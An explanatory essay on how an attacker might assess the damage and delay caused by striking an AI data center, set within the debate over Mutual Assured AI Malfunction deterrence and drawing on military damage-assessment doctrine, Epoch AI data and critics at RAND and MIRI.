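# Assessing the damage and delay after a strike on an AI facility

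## What damage assessment measures, and what an AI facility contains

The most capable AI models are developed in data centers, which are large, fixed buildings full of specialized computers. A missile, a drone or a saboteur can damage them. Iranian strikes in 2026 hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some strategists expect that states will one day attack such sites to hold back a rival's AI program. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence proposed in 2025, holds that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

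After a strike on an AI facility, the attacker would need to know whether it had delayed the rival, and by how much. The delay depends on the damage, but also on what the rival can repair or replace and what it already had elsewhere, so photographs of a burned roof are not enough to estimate it. Armed forces have a procedure for assessing this, and it is a reasonable place to start, although its standard categories are for buildings, vehicles and runways.

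### Three levels of damage

Battle damage assessment (called bomb damage assessment in older texts) is the judgment of what an attack physically damaged, what stopped working, and how that affected the wider system. The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) illustrates these levels with a headquarters building. The physical finding is that structural damage covers 40 percent of the west wing. The functional finding is that the wing housed sensitive communications equipment and that command from the building has ceased. The finding for the target system, which analysts could not have inferred from the 40 percent figure alone, is that commanders in the forward area have lost much of their coordination and must fall back on slower and more vulnerable communications.

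Physical damage is the easiest kind to see. Analysts assess it from aircraft video, pilots' reports, observers on the ground, imagery, intercepted signals and open sources. Under the student guide that the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish for their Joint Targeting School, analysts rate damage to a building as light, moderate or severe according to the share of it affected. They grade their confidence in each judgment as "confirmed" (95 percent or better), "probable" (better than even) or "possible" (worse than even). Early reports usually rest on a single visual source. The defender may also have altered the scene to make the damage look smaller or larger than it is.

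Assessing functional damage is mostly inference. Analysts use the physical findings and any other intelligence they have to estimate what the site can still do and how long its owner will need to restore or replace the function. The guide's factors for that estimate include spare parts, backup or alternative ways of doing the same job, the expected length of the war, and the enemy's determination to rebuild. The guide also requires a baseline estimate of what the site normally produced, made before the attack, so that analysts can compare it with what the site can produce afterward. According to the guide, analysts often have "relatively little information" for assessing functional damage.

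To assess the target system, specialists, usually at national level, combine the functional findings on every struck site and judge what the enemy as a whole can no longer do. If the target is an AI program, the system is the whole program, including all its sites, people and suppliers. An attacker who wants to know how long a strike has delayed the program needs an assessment at this level.

The reports come out in phases, which don't fully match the levels. An initial report covers physical damage and includes an early guess about function. A supplemental report covers both again, drawing on more sources and more time. The system report comes last, and the Joint Chiefs' guide sets no deadline for it, calling its timeline "collection dependent". The US Air Force manual states, "Instantaneous ground truth is impossible." Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, a 2025 essay on how officials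 talk about bombing results, says that confirming such things as whether an underground facility survived often takes weeks, not hours. After the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, 2025, the early Pentagon assessment was labeled "low confidence", according to the BBC's *Damaged or destroyed*. The final assessment was still unfinished on July 10, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intel community’s ‘final’ assessment on Iran strikes* (2025).

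Even counts of physical damage can be badly wrong. According to Just Security, US Central Command relied on pilots' reports in 1991 and believed that air power had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armored divisions before the ground war began. CIA analysts found far less damage in satellite pictures, and when the ground forces went in, many of the tanks still worked. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots thought they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, but a team on the ground later confirmed 93 hit and 26 completely destroyed. Unlike a tank, a data center does not move, so an attacker should at least know whether it hit the right building. But a data center that has been hit may not be out of action, and in Kosovo even the ground team's count showed more than three tanks hit for each one completely destroyed.

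US doctrine combines the damage assessment with a separate review of how the weapons performed. Staff use both to recommend whether to strike again, given the enemy's remaining capability and its potential to recover. The manuals more or less admit that the timing is awkward. Commanders want the recommendation early, and the unit that made the attack may propose another at once, on physical evidence alone, but evidence about function and the wider target system arrives later. An attacker worried about a rival's AI program would thus have to decide whether to strike again when it had seen the physical damage but still knew little about the effect on the program.

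One question in the 1998 manual is whether the enemy can and will compensate for the damage "through substitution". For a bridge, that means using another bridge, but working out what it means for an AI program requires knowing what the building does and does not hold.

### What is in the building

An AI data center is built to run accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Engineers mount accelerators in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a 2025 overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is enough power for a hundred American homes and about ten times what a rack draws in an ordinary data center. Google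 and Amazon also install accelerators of their own design.

The chips are of little use individually. Fast links connect them within a rack, and switches connect the racks, so that many thousands of chips can work on one problem. A group of chips connected this way is called a cluster. Storage drives hold the training data, the code and the files the work produces. So much power in a small space would overheat the equipment, so pumps push liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The heat then passes into water and, through large chillers, to the outside air. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

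Epoch AI estimates that at peak operation, servers draw 1.53 watts for every watt that goes to their GPUs. Switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4, for a total of 2.44 watts. The GPUs therefore account for about 41 percent of the site's draw, and everything that supports them accounts for the rest. The loss of function after a strike can be greater or less than the physical damage suggests. A site without electricity can't compute even if every chip is intact, while a site with a ruined hall may keep working in the others.

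OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI puts its cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. The company xAI reportedly built its first large site, Colossus 1, much faster, in 122 days.

An AI facility may train models, run them, or do both. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Inference is running the finished model, to serve users or do other work. If a strike stops inference, the owner loses customers and output right away, while a strike that stops training delays the next model. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, which make up the model and are enough to run it. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can restart. Weights and checkpoints are files stored on drives in the building, and there may be copies on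 drives a thousand miles away.

### What is outside it

A good part of an AI program is outside the building. The researchers and engineers mostly work elsewhere, and copies of the data and code can be anywhere. Knowledge of better methods can also be anywhere, and it matters because progress in AI comes from algorithms as well as hardware. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, so that halving the computation needed for a result counts as doubling the hardware. An attack on a building reduces effective compute by removing hardware, but the algorithms remain.

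An AI developer that rents from several cloud companies already has its computing spread over many buildings. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These companies divide their regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers and built to fail independently of the others.

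A developer that loses its largest site can use its other sites, but it may still lose a large share of its computing capacity. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). By Epoch AI's count, the largest single site held about 300,000 in June 2025 and the record was doubling every seven months, which would put it somewhat above half a million by December. If the three developers had split their total equally, each would have had at most about 1.3 million, and a site of record size would have held two-fifths or more of one developer's supply. The actual split was surely unequal, so this share is only a rough guide.

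Chips on order also affect how long a strike would delay a developer. Customers had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's reference estimate puts only 16 million in operation, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to service. The other 4 million or so were not yet in service, so an attack on a working site would not have hit them. A developer whose site was struck could not have obtained all of these chips, because other customers had already paid for them.

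Outside analysts can supply part of the baseline that functional assessment needs, which is how much a site could compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits, and covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. It gives much less information about what a site was computing, or for whom. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user, so an attacker who knew only the owner would be wrong about whose program a strike had delayed.

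### Setback and outage

Two lengths of time are easy to confuse here. The outage is the time for which the struck site itself stays out of use. The setback belongs to the program, and it needs a milestone, such as the end of a particular training run or the arrival of a model with a given ability:

setback = (date the program reaches the milestone after the strike) − (date it would have reached it without the strike)

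An observer with good enough sources could eventually learn when the program reaches the milestone. No one, including the rival, can observe when it would have done so without the strike, so that date has to be estimated from a model of how the program was going. Suppose a developer planned to finish a run in June and, after a strike, finishes in September. The strike set the run back three months if the original schedule was realistic, but only one month if hardware faults would have delayed the run until August anyway. Two analysts can therefore agree on all the physical damage and still disagree about the setback, because they disagree about the rival's prospects before the strike.

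Recovery time also depends on which tasks are necessary and which can run in parallel, so it can't be found by adding up a list of repairs. Teams can look for a new cluster, copy the data and reinstall the software at the same time, in which case the slowest necessary task determines how long the work takes. When one task has to wait for another, their times add. Some tasks may be unnecessary, because a program that can either rebuild or move will take the quicker route if it prioritizes speed. The time until work resumes is therefore that of the quickest available route, and each route takes as long as its slowest chain of tasks.

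An outage can last much longer than the setback it causes, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A strike leaves a building unusable for 18 months and interrupts a training run whose latest off-site checkpoint is one day old. The developer takes 20 days to free a cluster of equal size and speed at another site, copy the files and set up the software. The run then resumes from the checkpoint and repeats the lost day, so the setback is 21 days.

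The setback depends heavily on the inputs. If the replacement cluster is half as fast and the run had 60 days to go, the remaining 61 days of work take 122 days. With the 20-day wait, the run ends after 142 days instead of 60, a setback of 82 days. If the run was already 90 days old and the only checkpoints were in the building, the developer has to start over, and the setback is 110 days even with an equally fast cluster. If the building in that last case reopens after only ten days, with its chips intact but the files lost, the outage is ten days and the setback is 100.

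The three-week delay in the original example is not the only effect of the strike. The cluster that the developer freed had been doing other work, perhaps serving customers or training another model, and that work must now wait or shrink. The program also has one fewer large site than planned for 18 months. This barely affects the run in progress, but a run planned for the following year that needed both clusters together might slip by much more than three weeks.

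## The view that strikes can cause a lasting delay

The best-known argument that sabotage could delay an AI program long enough to matter is the MAIM proposal, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think states are already heading for a standoff in which each expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence alone. They want to make that standoff more stable, and they do not advocate attacks.

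Sabotage here covers covert interference, cyberattacks, missile strikes and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said states should develop cyberattacks so that they need not resort to physical strikes, which he called "pretty needless". Bombing a building is therefore only one of the ways he expects delay to come about, and he prefers cyberattacks.

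### Why a few months might matter

In the interview, Hendrycks gave the example of OpenAI, which had perhaps 200 researchers. Once an AI could do their work really well, the company could run 100,000 copies of it, each working at a hundred times human speed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call it the most plausible path to AI dominance. They say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the start of a recursion.

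On that timescale, a modest setback could change who gets there first. Two of the critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. If the gap is four months, a six-month setback puts the leader two months behind, as long as the attacker's own program continues undisturbed. But because the gap is so narrow, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either state could get decisively ahead, in which case neither would have much need to sabotage the other.

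A government would also have to believe all this strongly enough to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", though they think either might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that national security officials could grow more afraid of a rival gaining a decisive advantage even while it remains deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the early steps need no such conviction, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks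 against it.

### Why the hardware is exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, out of reach of conventional weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that a buried site would take three to five times as long to build. Epoch AI gives a build time of about two years for OpenAI's site at Abilene, so a buried version would take six to ten years, and the chips first planned for it would be long out of date by then. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, so a buried version would take only a year or two. The added time therefore depends a good deal on the builder.

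Hiding an AI project would not be an easy alternative to fortifying its facilities. Hendrycks told Frazier that a trillion-dollar data center in the desert would be visible to satellites, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He also thought that securing an American AI company against another state would take many years and damage its competitiveness, since a large share of its researchers are foreign nationals who might have to leave or obtain clearances.

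Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of top AI chips "for months or years", because that supply is easily disrupted. The length of the setback depends more on this than on the state of the building, because a developer that can quickly get new chips elsewhere loses little time. Hendrycks and Khoja give no calculation for the range, although other analysts have modeled how fast a rival could replace lost computing power.

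The owner could defend all of this, but defense takes time and money that would otherwise go into research, so a credible threat of attack can slow a program even if no attack occurs. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney likewise argues that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage, and that even a successful American effort to protect it might take long enough for China to catch up.

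Events in the Gulf in 2026 support part of this view. According to The Conversation (2026), commercial data centers are large and relatively fragile and lack dedicated air defenses, and Iran may have struck those in the UAE and Bahrain simply because it could. The war then led the UAE to rethink a planned 5-gigawatt AI complex, among the largest outside the United States, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites would replace a single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi.

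This is good evidence that a threat can force a defender to redesign, which is the kind of setback Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. But it also complicates their case, which relies on concentrated hardware, because the UAE responded to danger by planning to spread its hardware out. If it completes the new design, an attack on any one site will remove a smaller share of its computing power. The exposure that MAIM relies on may exist today but not last.

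### What counts as success

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need to prevent superintelligence, which is a lower standard than the word "deterrence" might suggest. It is meant to forestall destabilizing development, and the conflict it would bring, "for some years until states can transition to a more verifiably stable deterrence regime". Hendrycks and his original co-authors did not intend the standoff to last indefinitely either. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, which they describe as ongoing preemption.

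Hendrycks and Khoja were answering an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that halts its AI program under threat loses the program, just as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and risk the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept for the sake of argument that a rival might race at any cost, but claim that the threat would still be useful. If other states tie their threats to especially risky methods, above all the intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose slower and safer ones. If it continues anyway, it has to spend on protection. If it also refuses every demand for talks and inspection, the other states learn something about its intentions.

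The delay of "some years" comes from caution, expense and actual damage together, so no single strike has to cause all of it. On this view, a strike that delays the rival by three months may be worthwhile if the prospect of more strikes keeps the rival from using its fastest method for another two years, though an analyst who measured only the three months would call it a failure.

An uncertain setback can also deter a government, which has to consider the bad outcomes of a project worth many billions as well as the average one. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grants in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a risk-averse leadership might hold back if it thought sabotage likely enough to ruin the project, even when the expected gain favored going ahead. He also warns that fear or ambition could push leaders to go ahead, and he doubts that sabotage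 can do more than delay a project.

Sources differ on how much delay is enough. Delaney's threshold is six months. He estimates a 70 percent chance, roughly, that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China takes action delaying American AI by at least six months at 60 percent. If both happen, he puts the chance that the United States backs down at 60 percent as well. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The second estimate combines China's willingness to attack with the effect of the attack, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of physical damage. An attack could also meet Delaney's threshold and still provide only a fraction of the "some years" that Hendrycks and Khoja want.

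### Repeated measures in place of one good estimate

An attacker that relied on a single strike would need to know fairly accurately how far it had set its rival back before deciding whether it could relax. The MAIM proposal relies instead on an escalation ladder, with measures that range from small, covert and narrowly aimed to large, open and broadly damaging. The usual argument for a ladder is that it gives the rival chances to back down. MIRI notes that it also lets an attacker that is unsure whether the early measures will work try them and see whether it needs to go further.

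Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows what repetition does. Let *W* be the undisturbed work the rival still has to do, *s* the setback from each measure, and *i* the interval between measures, all in months. If the attacker acts at the start of every interval, then roughly

time to finish = *W* / (1 − *s*/*i*)

If a rival has 12 months of work left, a setback of three months every six months doubles the time it needs to 24 months. The total delay is a year, although no single measure sets the rival back more than three months. If each setback (*s*) were as long as the interval between setbacks (*i*), the rival would never finish.

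Now suppose the attacker has overestimated, and each measure sets the rival back only two months. The rival then finishes after 18 months, a total delay of only six. The error grows instead of cancelling out, since a setback one-third smaller than estimated halves the total delay. The ladder gives the attacker a chance to correct the mistake, because after two or three rounds it may notice that the rival is further along than expected, and can then act sooner or more forcefully.

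The formula also holds only if the rival neither adapts nor retaliates. A developer that dispersed its hardware after the first attack would make *s* smaller each time. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, covert sabotage by both sides commonly slowed both programs without halting either, which is roughly what the formula gives when *s* is well below *i*. Abecassis counts this against MAIM, but it could count in favor by the standard of "some years" if the slowdown were large enough. A few war games can't establish whether it would be.

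An attacker that strikes to send a message hardly needs a damage estimate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that where other communication has failed, early escalations are themselves a message that the rival has crossed a line. A cyberattack that delayed a training run by two days could send that message as well as one that delayed it by two weeks.

Mistakes on the escalation ladder are harder to correct when time is short. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's progress. It might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake ordinary activity for a threat and attack needlessly. An attacker can also misjudge the setback after a strike. One that overestimates it waits while the rival finishes, and one that underestimates it escalates further against what may be a nuclear power.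 Arnold fears that very rapid progress would leave no time to find out which mistake a government was making. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defense of MAIM against the alternatives, but it doesn't help an attacker estimate the setback.

### Transparency obtained under threat

The missing information might come from the rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of an attack gives states leverage to demand transparency measures such as inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone" when deciding whether to attack. These measures include verifying the location of chips and inspecting data centers with the help of AI. Inspections that began before any attack would be especially useful to an analyst because they would show what the program was doing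 and how fast it was progressing, which is the baseline for measuring any setback.

Abecassis objects that using the threat of attack to obtain inspections is circular. To threaten an attack if a rival crosses a red line, a state must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it. For AI research inside a foreign company, it can't reliably do that without the inspections the threat was supposed to obtain. The only alternative he sees is to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI development, including some outside AI altogether. He calls this apparently unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail. It would also change MAIM from a threat to make the project fail into a threat to punish the country, which he considers far more dangerous. He says any transparency a state obtained this way would need "the utmost scrutiny" before anyone trusted it.

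Hendrycks and Khoja describe a way out of this circle, though they don't discuss it explicitly. In their account, deterrence begins with espionage and threats, which each state can carry out alone, and develops into international verification. They say the first threats can be vague, and point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how large an attack would bring retaliation. A vague threat, backed by espionage, might persuade a rival to accept a little transparency. That would allow more precise red lines, which could support stricter inspection. They add that states won't rush to adopt verification without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

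If it works, this breaks the circle, because each round starts with slightly better information than the last. The first round is the weak point, because espionage has to be good enough without help from inspections. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States is "basically an open book" to China in AI. Arnold thinks that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, though the leading Chinese firms release more of their models openly. If they are both right, China could make a well-informed threat today, but the United States might not be able to. The verification tools were also immature at the time of the debate. Arnold wrote in August 2025 that AI-assisted verification did not yet exist, and a month later Hendrycks and Khoja called the research on putting such measures into practice "early yet promising".

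A refusal to allow inspection would also be hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its sites and rejects inspection, despite repeated escalation, will have amply confirmed its belligerent intentions. Hardening alone can't confirm such intentions, since the UAE is hardening its sites after a war in which Iran bombed data centers in the country.

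## The view that strikes buy little time, and that the attacker cannot be sure how much

Critics of MAIM often claim both that sabotage would delay an AI program only briefly and that the attacker could not tell how long the delay was. A person can hold either view without the other. An analyst might be confident that a strike would delay the rival by two to four weeks, and a government that believed this would see little point in a single strike. If the estimate were instead three months to three years, the government might go ahead, since even the shortest delay would be long enough to matter, but it would not know when the delay would end.

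The claims are also slightly in tension, because someone who thinks outsiders can learn almost nothing about a foreign AI program has less reason to be sure that it would recover quickly. The critics mostly avoid this problem by basing their argument for a short delay on things anyone can know without spying, such as how easy it is to copy files and how many data centers a large country has.

### Why the delay might be short

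Abecassis of MIRI considers several kinds of sabotage and expects them to slow a program down without stopping it. If an attacker tampered with a training run, for example, the developers would plausibly notice long before the run ended, because they track a model's performance closely during the main phase of training. They could then restart the run or continue from the last good version.

Abecassis grants that developers might not notice damage at once. If they save a copy every day but take three weeks to spot the damage, they lose three weeks of work and need a copy at least that old. They would know about a bombing immediately, so they could go back to the newest copy that survived. That would recover the saved data, but they would still need somewhere to run it if the strike destroyed their hardware.

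Abecassis argues that an attack would rarely reach enough of the AI hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only a minority of the machines it could have. AI hardware varies in design, and different organizations operate it in different places. Operators would probably identify a destructive cyberattack and stop it before it spread to most of the machines, by turning off the power if necessary. Abecassis thinks missiles and drones face a similar difficulty.

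Two critics at RAND argue that the scale of the AI industry makes it hard to cripple by attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), says that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively, and that crippling it by physical attack would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks". He adds that attacks small enough to hide or deny may also achieve less, so a state that wants to avoid retaliation may have to settle for a shorter delay.

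How much hardware a strike must destroy depends on what the attacker wants to delay. Hundreds of targets is a reasonable figure for a country's whole AI industry. An attacker worried about one developer's project has far fewer to consider. Epoch AI's counts for the end of 2025 suggest, very roughly, that one site of record size could have held two-fifths of a leading developer's computing power. Mueller also warns that a country can defend most of its AI industry and gain little, because an adversary can attack the weak points that remain, and the most consequential ones may not be obvious. A large industry that relies on a few suppliers could therefore be easier to delay than the number of its buildings suggests.

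Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center and move training to another one in the meantime. They also think AI development is becoming less tied to any particular place, as developers learn to train models across several sites and make progress through better algorithms.

These arguments are better evidence that the delay would be limited than that it would be short. A developer that can rebuild a site may still have to wait about two years, the time the Abilene site took to build. Moving to another cluster is much faster if one of the right size is free, but Wildeford and Delaney don't estimate how often that would be the case. They seem to know that this part of their case is less certain. In their point-by-point comparison with nuclear deterrence, they mark the visibility of AI development as a clear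 failure but give the success of attacks only a question mark.

In a comment under the article, a defender of MAIM replied that states are already fully capable of crippling any AI project that needs a "vast centralization of compute". The commenter accepted that future projects might need less centralized computing, but suggested that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize anyway. So both sides expect the vulnerability to shrink if nobody acts to preserve it. They disagree about how vulnerable AI projects are today and whether states would deliberately keep them vulnerable.

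Recommendations from RAND authors suggest that American AI developers could not yet withstand an attack without serious disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly so that conflict does not disrupt its technological progress. Mazarr likewise recommends dispersal, hardening and redundancy. Mueller's chapter notes that a country pays for most such protection in advance, and that private companies may resist the loss of efficiency. On this evidence, a defender has to invest in quick recovery beforehand, and some may not have done so by the time of the attack.

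### What the tabletop exercises can show

Abecassis saw sabotage slow both sides' programs in the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, where participants play out an AI race between the United States and China. As of April 2025, he had not encountered a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this "a limited sample".

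The games are few, and they also can't measure delay directly. No data center is damaged in a tabletop exercise, so the players, the referee or the rules have to set how long each attack delays the developer. If whoever sets the delay already believes that developers recover quickly, sabotage will look weak, and the game will appear to confirm that belief. These exercises may show how people under pressure respond to sabotage, such as whether they retaliate or negotiate, but they are poor evidence about how long it takes to replace a cooling system or retrain a model.

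Abecassis also argues that delay alone does not seem enough to deter a rival on its way to possible world dominance. That may be right, but an attacker might want the extra time anyway.

Whether a short delay is worth having depends partly on what the attacker must spend and risk to get it. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would need very little investment, and that a state has little reason to hold back from such an attack even if its chance of success is tiny. A missile strike on a nuclear power is riskier because the victim might retaliate. If the victim hit the attacker's AI program in return, the attacker would have to subtract its own setback from its rival's. Mueller thinks a state that was losing the race might accept such an exchange, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen.

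### Why the attacker might not know the length

Wildeford and Delaney's more confident objection is about visibility. A state can usually see a nuclear attack coming, but it may not be able to see AI development if developers come to spread their work over many sites or conceal it. Even if the work continues in the open, a rival may find it too hard to judge what the resulting AI can do. Better satellites would help with only the first problem, because a photograph might show that a new building is in operation but not how capable the model inside is.

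Abecassis argues that even the developers can't predict what their models will be able to do. They have not been able to say in advance how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, for example. They can also improve a model a good deal after its main training run, through further training and better tools, in ways they don't entirely foresee. A foreign government has the same trouble, and must also use espionage to interpret what the developers think.

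Abecassis was explaining why it is hard to draw a red line around dangerous AI, but the argument applies equally to measuring a setback. That measurement requires knowing when the program would have reached its milestone without the strike. If the developer didn't know that date, the attacker could not have learned it by spying on the developer. The delay is also harder to estimate because a model can be improved after the main training run. A developer whose training cluster was destroyed may still have a finished model elsewhere, and could perhaps reach the next milestone by improving it.

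Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the best-known argument about poor intelligence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary of March 2025. As Mazarr restates it, they found it hard to imagine a state having reliable enough intelligence on its rival's AI progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", with a great risk of misperception, and wrote that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

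In his later chapter, Mueller again expects outsiders to have difficulty monitoring the rate of progress precisely. He adds that leaders' beliefs about that rate matter more for stability than the rate itself. If so, a government would act on a mistaken estimate of the setback as readily as on a correct one.

The RAND commentary was about the decision to attack, but an attacker that has already struck has other questions. Suppose a government believed that its rival was between 4 and 12 months from a milestone, and after a strike somehow learned that the rival now needed exactly 14 months. The setback could be anything from 2 to 10 months, so the government would still be largely unable to tell whether the strike had been worth it. But it would know how long it had before the rival finished, without needing to know the size of the setback.

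Even if the government knew that the strike had delayed the rival by exactly three months, but had learned nothing else, it would now expect the rival to finish in 7 to 15 months, a range as wide as its original estimate. An attacker that started with poor knowledge of the program therefore cannot work out when it would need to act again from an accurate damage assessment alone.

The delay is also hard to estimate if AI develops as Mazarr expects. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and arrive in some fields well before others. No single milestone would then measure the whole program's progress, and one strike could delay an AI for biology by a year while barely affecting one for writing software. However, steady trends are easier for an analyst to project than sudden jumps. Delaney, in the later review, describes progress so far as fairly steady and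 says a large jump would be surprising.

Delaney's review is also more optimistic than the article with Wildeford about how much at least one side can see. Delaney considers China a competent actor with advanced espionage, and doubts that American projects will be secure enough to keep it from tracking their technical work. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, calling security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". Delaney adds that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than following its current development by spying. A well-placed spy might therefore be able to report that training had resumed, and from which copy, but not when the model would become dangerous. Even Mazarr makes better intelligence one of the four parts of his alternative to MAIM, which suggests that he does not think the task hopeless.

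Wildeford and Delaney conclude that a state can't credibly threaten an attack if it lacks confidence that the attack would work. But the same uncertainty can make the defender hesitate, and it isn't clear whose doubts would matter more. Hendrycks and Khoja object that Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, which MAIM does not rely on. That objection is fair on matters such as attributing an attack, but any sabotage has to delay the project if it is meant to stop the rival from succeeding.

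### Delaney's six-month test

In a later review, Delaney sets a threshold for how much delay would matter, which is unusual in this debate. The threshold is six months, about the lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney had estimated for the United States.

Delaney's estimates imply a 42 percent chance (0.70 × 0.60) that sabotage causes a six-month delay. Delaney's own figure of about 25 percent, which is easy to misread as the chance that sabotage works, is lower because it also includes a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. Neither figure counts attacks with other motives, such as those China might make during a war over Taiwan.

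Delaney's middle estimate of 60 percent covers both whether China would attack and whether the attacks would cause a substantial delay, so it implies more confidence in sabotage than it seems to. The attacks would have to succeed 60 percent of the time if China were certain to attack, and 75 percent of the time if the chance of an attack were 80 percent. Delaney's stated reason for not going higher is a doubt about willingness, that China might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. On these numbers, Delaney thinks China would probably cause a substantial delay if it did attack.

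Delaney's figures don't apply to a strike on one data center. They cover attacks ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, several of which China could combine, although he considers the most extreme ones much less likely. They also count setbacks of six months and six years equally as successes, and a setback of five months as a failure, so nobody can calculate an expected setback from them. The figures are one analyst's judgments, and they don't include an estimate of whether China would know afterward what it had achieved.

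One of Delaney's examples shows that a project can be delayed without being damaged. China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or only claim that it had. Either way, the United States might not dare to use the resulting model for sensitive military work. Its engineers might then spend months checking a model that had nothing wrong with it. China couldn't estimate this delay from physical evidence, because it would depend entirely on how long the Americans took to trust their model again.

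### Where the two camps part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that neither camp has established. The length of the delay depends on surviving data, repairs and replacement computing power. How well an attacker could estimate it depends on what outsiders can observe and how reliable their judgment is.

- **What data survives.** Abecassis expects developers to return to the last good version of a model. After a bombing they can do so only if a recent copy was somewhere else.
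- **How long repair takes.** Wildeford and Delaney are right that a developer can rebuild a data center, but a few weeks of repairs and two years of construction have very different effects on a program.
- **How fast the developer can replace lost capacity.** Moving a training run requires a suitable cluster to move it to. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could cut off the supply of the best hardware for months or years, while the RAND authors emphasize how much hardware a large country would have left.
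- **What outsiders can see.** The critics doubt that a rival could follow an AI program closely enough to act on what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja think determined intelligence services could, and Delaney largely agrees where China is watching the United States.
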